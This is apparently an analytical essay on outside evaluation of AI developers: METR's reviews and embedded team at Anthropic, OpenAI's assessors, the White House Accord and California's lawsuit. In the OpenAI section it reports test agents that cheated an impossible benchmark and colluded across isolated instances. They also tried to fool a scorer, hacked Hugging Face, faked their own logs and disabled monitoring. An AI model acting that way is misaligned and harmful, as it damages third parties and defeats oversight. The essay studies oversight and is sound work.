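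METR judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements. The redactions were fairly small and covered subjects such as training methods and the differences between models. METR considered them justified. The only ones that mattered to its conclusions concerned the computing estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and Anthropic agreed to tell readers that it had shared this information with METR. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes.

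### Harsher reviews, and a report on four companies

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read the unredacted text and applied the same four criteria to the redactions. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR found the risk low but was concerned that the model might recognize when someone was testing it.

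In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Automated R&D means AI models doing much of the work of building better ones. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR wrote a second review that took those plans into account.

For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. This time Anthropic did not ask for comments on specific redactions, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold the material. Readers therefore cannot assume that a favorable opinion about redactions in one review applies to the next.

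METR also planned to assess risk across the whole industry, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a first attempt, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that the companies use internally, which outsiders normally see very little of. METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and wrote a private report for each company. When it announced the results, METR explained that the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

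METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside the company's control, but could not have made it very robust (URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026)). METR also said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

A company could leave the exercise without any public announcement, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. This condition probably made it easier for four rivals to agree to take part, but it also makes the report harder to interpret, because readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left.

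### Amodei's pledge and the dispute over publication

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether each developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether training processes, as well as finished models, produced the behavior the developer intended. He said they should also be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

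Anthropic's older terms still applied ten days after the pledge. On September 22 METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, for which it had ten business days of API access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

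The report was embarrassing because both companies had publicly promised editorial freedom. A person told Reuters for a later story, carried by CNA, that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Two days after the first report, Anthropic published terms in which it gave up any veto over METR's findings. OpenAI still publicly supported the editorial independence it had endorsed in September.

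The fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an engineer is unlikely to criticize a manager in front of a company observer, and a ban on working at two developers would make it harder to compare companies, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report.

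### What METR may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the new arrangement on October 15. The six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic staff can tell them what they would tell a colleague who works on the same risks. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, and should hold no equity in the company.

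METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The first two exceptions are understandable, although a company can make a damaging memo privileged by involving its lawyers. The exception for architecture could affect METR's conclusions more. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it produced, because a model that does much of its reasoning without writing it down can't be judged by its written reasoning. That is partly a question about architecture, so METR may have to rely on Anthropic's answer without being able to check it.

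Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can only object publicly, because the terms provide no arbitrator of the kind Brundage and colleagues proposed.

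Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, with different rights:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

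SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterward. Checking a biosecurity report before publication is reasonable because a careless detail might help someone make a weapon, but a general right of approval also lets a company block embarrassing findings.

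Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was also at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's. In September Anthropic said it was working on an agreement for Faculty to evaluate and attack its models and assess whether they behave as intended. The usual rule against selling consulting to an audited client would matter more for Faculty than for METR. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

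### How METR's own proposal compares

METR published its own proposal for such assessments on October 14, one day before Anthropic's announcement.

| What METR proposed | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|
| Private interviews with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the closed categories |
| Timely publication | No veto and no prior approval, but no reported deadline for redactions |
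| Openness about limits on access and about redactions | METR can describe the redactions and dispute them publicly |

The two sets of terms are most alike on openness. METR said its report would describe the scope and limitations of its work and the access it had, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

The match is weaker on interviews. Employees are allowed to talk to METR, but that permission doesn't guarantee that METR can interview anyone it chooses without a manager in the room. Employees can also decline, and the engineer who knows most about a failed test may have the strongest reason to refuse.

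A deadline for redactions would matter when a release is close. If METR finished a critical report two weeks before a launch and the company took three weeks to mark its redactions, customers would get the model before the report was published, even though the company never vetoed it.

### What METR has published since

On October 20, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

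Two more reports followed on November 5. For the longer one, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself.

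Access to unreleased models was important for this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models that finished training between July and October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including recent internal models raised the estimated growth in benchmark scores from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. An audit of only the public models would have had the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues describe.

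METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions.

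Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, since a public explanation of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor, but it could also justify hiding almost anything important about the pace of progress.

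McCandlish also said that this work was separate from the embedded team and had begun well before it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, whereas the October terms restrict redactions to narrow categories. Those categories don't obviously cover the causes of faster research, although the company might try to classify some of those causes as model architecture. The embedded team's first report should show how narrowly the categories are applied. As of November 5, METR's list of publications included no report identified as that team's work.

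In its second November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assesses what Anthropic said on the subject in August. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had also read the private version of the August report. Publicly, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not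 false, but readers would probably have imagined a smaller number, and only someone who could read both versions would have noticed the difference.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Resident examiners work inside the largest banks, where they can follow decisions as managers make them rather than rely on an annual report. METR's six staff have similar access at Anthropic.

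METR depends on Anthropic's consent for its access and can't order the company to do anything, whereas a bank examiner's power comes from the law. American bank supervisors can demand a bank's records, question its officers under oath, fine it, order it to stop an unsafe practice and remove executives. A bank that dislikes the findings can't end the examination.

If a bank supervisor finds that a bank has ignored its own safety limits for a month, it can order the bank to comply by a certain date. If METR finds the same at Anthropic, it can tell management and publish the finding, perhaps with some details removed, but it relies on others to act. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could act through the directors it elects, but it had not used its right to request an external review of the August risk report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

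METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings about individual banks are mostly confidential, because it can tell the public what it found. That may worry a listed company whose sales depend on trust in its products. Legal powers also don't guarantee that supervisors will use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings against it when it collapsed in 2023.

### Objections and replies

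Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that giving six researchers an employee's access also gives them an employee's volume of documents. He still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

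METR's November work supports his point. About two and a half people spent eleven weeks studying one question. At that rate, six people could study only two such questions at a time, or perhaps ten in a year without breaks. Amodei's list of tasks for them is much longer. A small team can still do useful work if it chooses its own questions and the company can't predict them, but it shouldn't imply that it has checked everything.

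SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. But Anthropic made its commitment publicly and would face awkward questions if it expelled METR's evaluators, especially now that it is publicly traded, so a sudden expulsion is unlikely. Public scrutiny gives less protection against smaller changes, such as slower answers to requests or fewer desks, because METR would have to notice them and be willing to report them.

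SE Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have a conflict of interest. METR's disclosure partly addresses the problem, because readers can take the ties into account. But METR could also exclude people with close ties from the team at Anthropic, as an accounting firm would.

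Experts quoted by Reuters were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR's record is the best answer to that concern. In May, METR told Anthropic that its reasoning was inadequate, and in November it published a finding that was uncomfortable for the company, two weeks before Anthropic's record share sale. Anthropic did not stop either publication. But METR did not accuse the company of a serious violation in either case, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would invite METR back after such an accusation.

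The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a more basic problem. In November METR had what it considered unprecedented access to data on Anthropic's research, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Even the benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. More access would not have resolved this uncertainty. Evaluators could agree with the company in advance on what it will measure, such as how long a sample of research tasks takes with and without AI. Embedded staff are well placed to ask for such measurements because they can find out what data exists before they need it.

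## OpenAI's outside assessors and the White House Accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company, with much less freedom than METR's embedded team got at Anthropic that October. In September, OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. In November, it signed agreements with four organizations, but many safety researchers consider the terms far narrower than what OpenAI had promised.

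### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on an internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

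Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. They thought they couldn't use this method because an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had apparently never set up such a scorer, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how it worked.

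Some agents also learned to fake parts of their own records, appearing to run one command while running another. The reviewers found this in more than 7% of the records they read, though every case was a small test and easy to spot. An auditor who relies on such records would need to know whether the agents could have altered them.

About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended for production. An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed this model.

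### The six-day review

OpenAI first gave the three reviewers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, two days at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how the company had selected the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them another two days and many more records. The number of transcripts they could examine rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR's free use of OpenAI's models during the review was worth about $400,000.

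Three people could not have read all this. As a rough illustration, a transcript of 2 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, contains about 1.5 million words, which would take one person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work. The reviewers therefore had AI agents read most of the material and pick out passages for them to check.

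These assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

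Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from GPT-5.6 Sol but can't rule them out. They say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI, which is surely right. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, if OpenAI's terms allowed it.

OpenAI limited the review to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. This scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. The reviewers couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had shut it off, even to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the reviewers' private report had more than 100. The reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important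 to their conclusions, except where noted.

They admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted it, though they stand by their conclusions.

Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The six-day investigation gave a good account of what the agents did but couldn't establish what in their training had made them willing to do it. METR has since argued for independent investigations that also trace an incident to its causes in training, and accepts that these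 could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

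OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

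OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI did not publicly explain what else the three had done.

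In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other safety officials, the three urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to protect open discussion between its researchers and external ones. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

Neither side has published enough to settle who is right. A company can reasonably dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to give details. But even if OpenAI's reasons were good, an engineer who knows that METR's main contact lost his job over his contact with METR, and doesn't know which rule he broke, will probably say less to the next evaluator.

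The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 may not reassure that engineer, because they apparently don't cover a conversation with METR. A written agreement with an evaluator could partly fill this gap by listing what staff may discuss and requiring the company to tell the evaluator if it disciplines anyone for discussing it.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed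 his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The text is one page long. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes much of it and describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
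3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the safeguards work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this, receives the internal and external reports, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The fourth layer is the most useful addition, because it sends the auditor's findings to a specific committee with authority inside the company. But the committee's directors answer to the company's owners, and the Accord apparently doesn't require anyone to publish the reports or send them to the government.

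The third layer is worded so broadly that it seems a company could satisfy the Accord by hiring either an auditor to examine its whole safety organization or an evaluator to run one set of tests on one model. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are supposed to work out standards together at regular meetings.

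Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Each company's own board committee oversees its compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name members or explain what it would do.

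A company that has publicly promised an outside audit will find it harder to refuse one, and OpenAI did cite the Accord when it announced its assessors. The promise would mean more if it set standards for the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality, for example if one hired the firm that had helped design its safeguards.

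Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so her company would benefit if the Accord's signatories adopted the minimum qualifications and accreditation she recommends. Her objection is still sound, because anyone can see that the definitions are missing. Her remedy is less complete. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships and face independent quality reviews, but she assumes that developers will hire their own assessors, an arrangement that was the main problem in Gujarat.

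### The four agreements of November 16

OpenAI announced its first "embedded assessors" on November 16 and offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, as each assessment requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quote the main terms.

| Assessor | Main question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards notice? | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems |
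| METR | What misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | Saved versions of the model from that run, samples of its behavior in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment tests leave out, and how could they improve? | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

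Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims suit an audit well because they are specific enough to be proven wrong. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

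OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

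Under an unusual clause, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an approved engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If it couldn't get the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

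This rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes. It works badly when OpenAI also controls the records, because the company could withhold both the logs and the confirmation. Apollo's best protection is the right to report a refusal, so it should state in its reports exactly how often OpenAI refused and on what subjects.

METR has a narrower scope and more freedom to set its own priorities. It is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. But a review of one run could miss problems in others, including in research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. As Mother Jones reports, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

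Transluce, Jacob Steinhardt's lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests are sound. This is valuable because a developer can honestly report a good result from a weak test.

Goodfire's task looks least like an audit. It builds tools for studying what happens inside a model, and will use them to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. The work may make the models safer, but if Goodfire later assessed those models, it would be judging its own work. Mowshowitz also notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, the refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, though it is awkward for an assessor to have a client that might buy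 it.

The length of stay has been reported only for Apollo. Press accounts also give no comparable redaction terms for the other three, so it is hard to judge how freely they could publish a serious finding.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On September 12 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November agreements fall well short of this. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. The two are presumably Apollo and Transluce, since both have lists of approved researchers.

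Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it criticizes come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. Mowshowitz is pleased that credible groups will do valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. But he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment, and he is troubled that OpenAI linked them to the Accord without mentioning the September promise.

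OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

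Her claim can be true even if an assessor's access is unlike an employee's. No employee sees everything, and OpenAI locked even its own researchers out of the model that attacked Hugging Face. But employees hear about problems they weren't looking for, in meetings, in messages and at lunch. An assessor with good data on four claims can test those claims thoroughly and still never hear about a problem outside them. Von Arx made the same point when she said that employees "help you find your blind spots."

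The missing standards are a fair reason for a cautious first phase, but they don't explain the whole gap. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and still let METR's team talk to staff much as colleagues would. OpenAI could partly keep its promise by letting assessors choose a few interviewees at random from each relevant team. That would also protect people who want to talk, because nobody could tell whether an assessor had picked them or they had volunteered.

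### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

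According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The state also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

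Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. That number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It doesn't mean there were 80 separate cyberattacks. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

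The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. If the court counted 80 violations against both, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million users who saw a misleading statement, they would total $5 billion. The orders and the surrender of profits may therefore matter more than the penalties, unless the court counts violations very broadly.

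The lawsuit could also make developers less open. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may respond by looking less hard for such failures or writing less about them, much as METR's reviewers feared that a harsh report might discourage future invitations. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, so silence could carry legal risks too. Judges could reduce the problem by imposing lighter penalties for failures that a company promptly reports.

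### How a court-appointed monitor would differ

The remedies IBTimes UK lists do not include a court-appointed monitor, an outsider who checks on a judge's behalf whether a company is obeying an order. The court could still appoint one if it ordered OpenAI to change its testing, or the two sides could agree to one in a settlement.

Apple had such a monitor after a federal judge found in 2013 that it had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. The judge appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, and made Apple pay him. Apple objected to his fees and to his requests to interview senior executives, and tried to have him removed. The judge refused, and an appeals court upheld her decision. But the appeals court had earlier ruled that he could check only whether Apple had a proper program for complying with competition law and was training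 its staff, not whether employees were still breaking the law.

How much a monitor at OpenAI could check would likewise depend on the wording of the order. If the order only required the company to have a policy on isolating its test agents, the monitor might do little more than confirm that the policy existed. If it required OpenAI to isolate the agents, keep tamper-resistant logs and let the monitor test both, the monitor could find out whether the safeguards worked.

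A court-appointed monitor would differ most clearly from an invited assessor in a dispute. If OpenAI refuses to let Apollo interview an engineer who isn't on the approved list, Apollo can report the refusal. A monitor whose court order covered such interviews could ask the judge to compel one, and the judge could hold OpenAI in contempt if it still refused. The judge would also decide which parts of the monitor's reports stayed confidential. OpenAI couldn't remove a critical monitor by declining to renew an agreement.

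Invited assessors can start now. Apollo could finish its four months before the lawsuit reaches trial, while a monitor appointed after a trial and appeals might arrive years after the tests that caused the harm. The judge would also face the European Commission's problem of finding independent experts in a small profession.

In a settlement, OpenAI could agree to keep admitting outside assessors for several years. A court order could set their minimum level of access, and a monitor with legal experience could resolve disputes over interviews and redactions. The assessors would supply the technical knowledge, and OpenAI would need the court's permission to withdraw their access.
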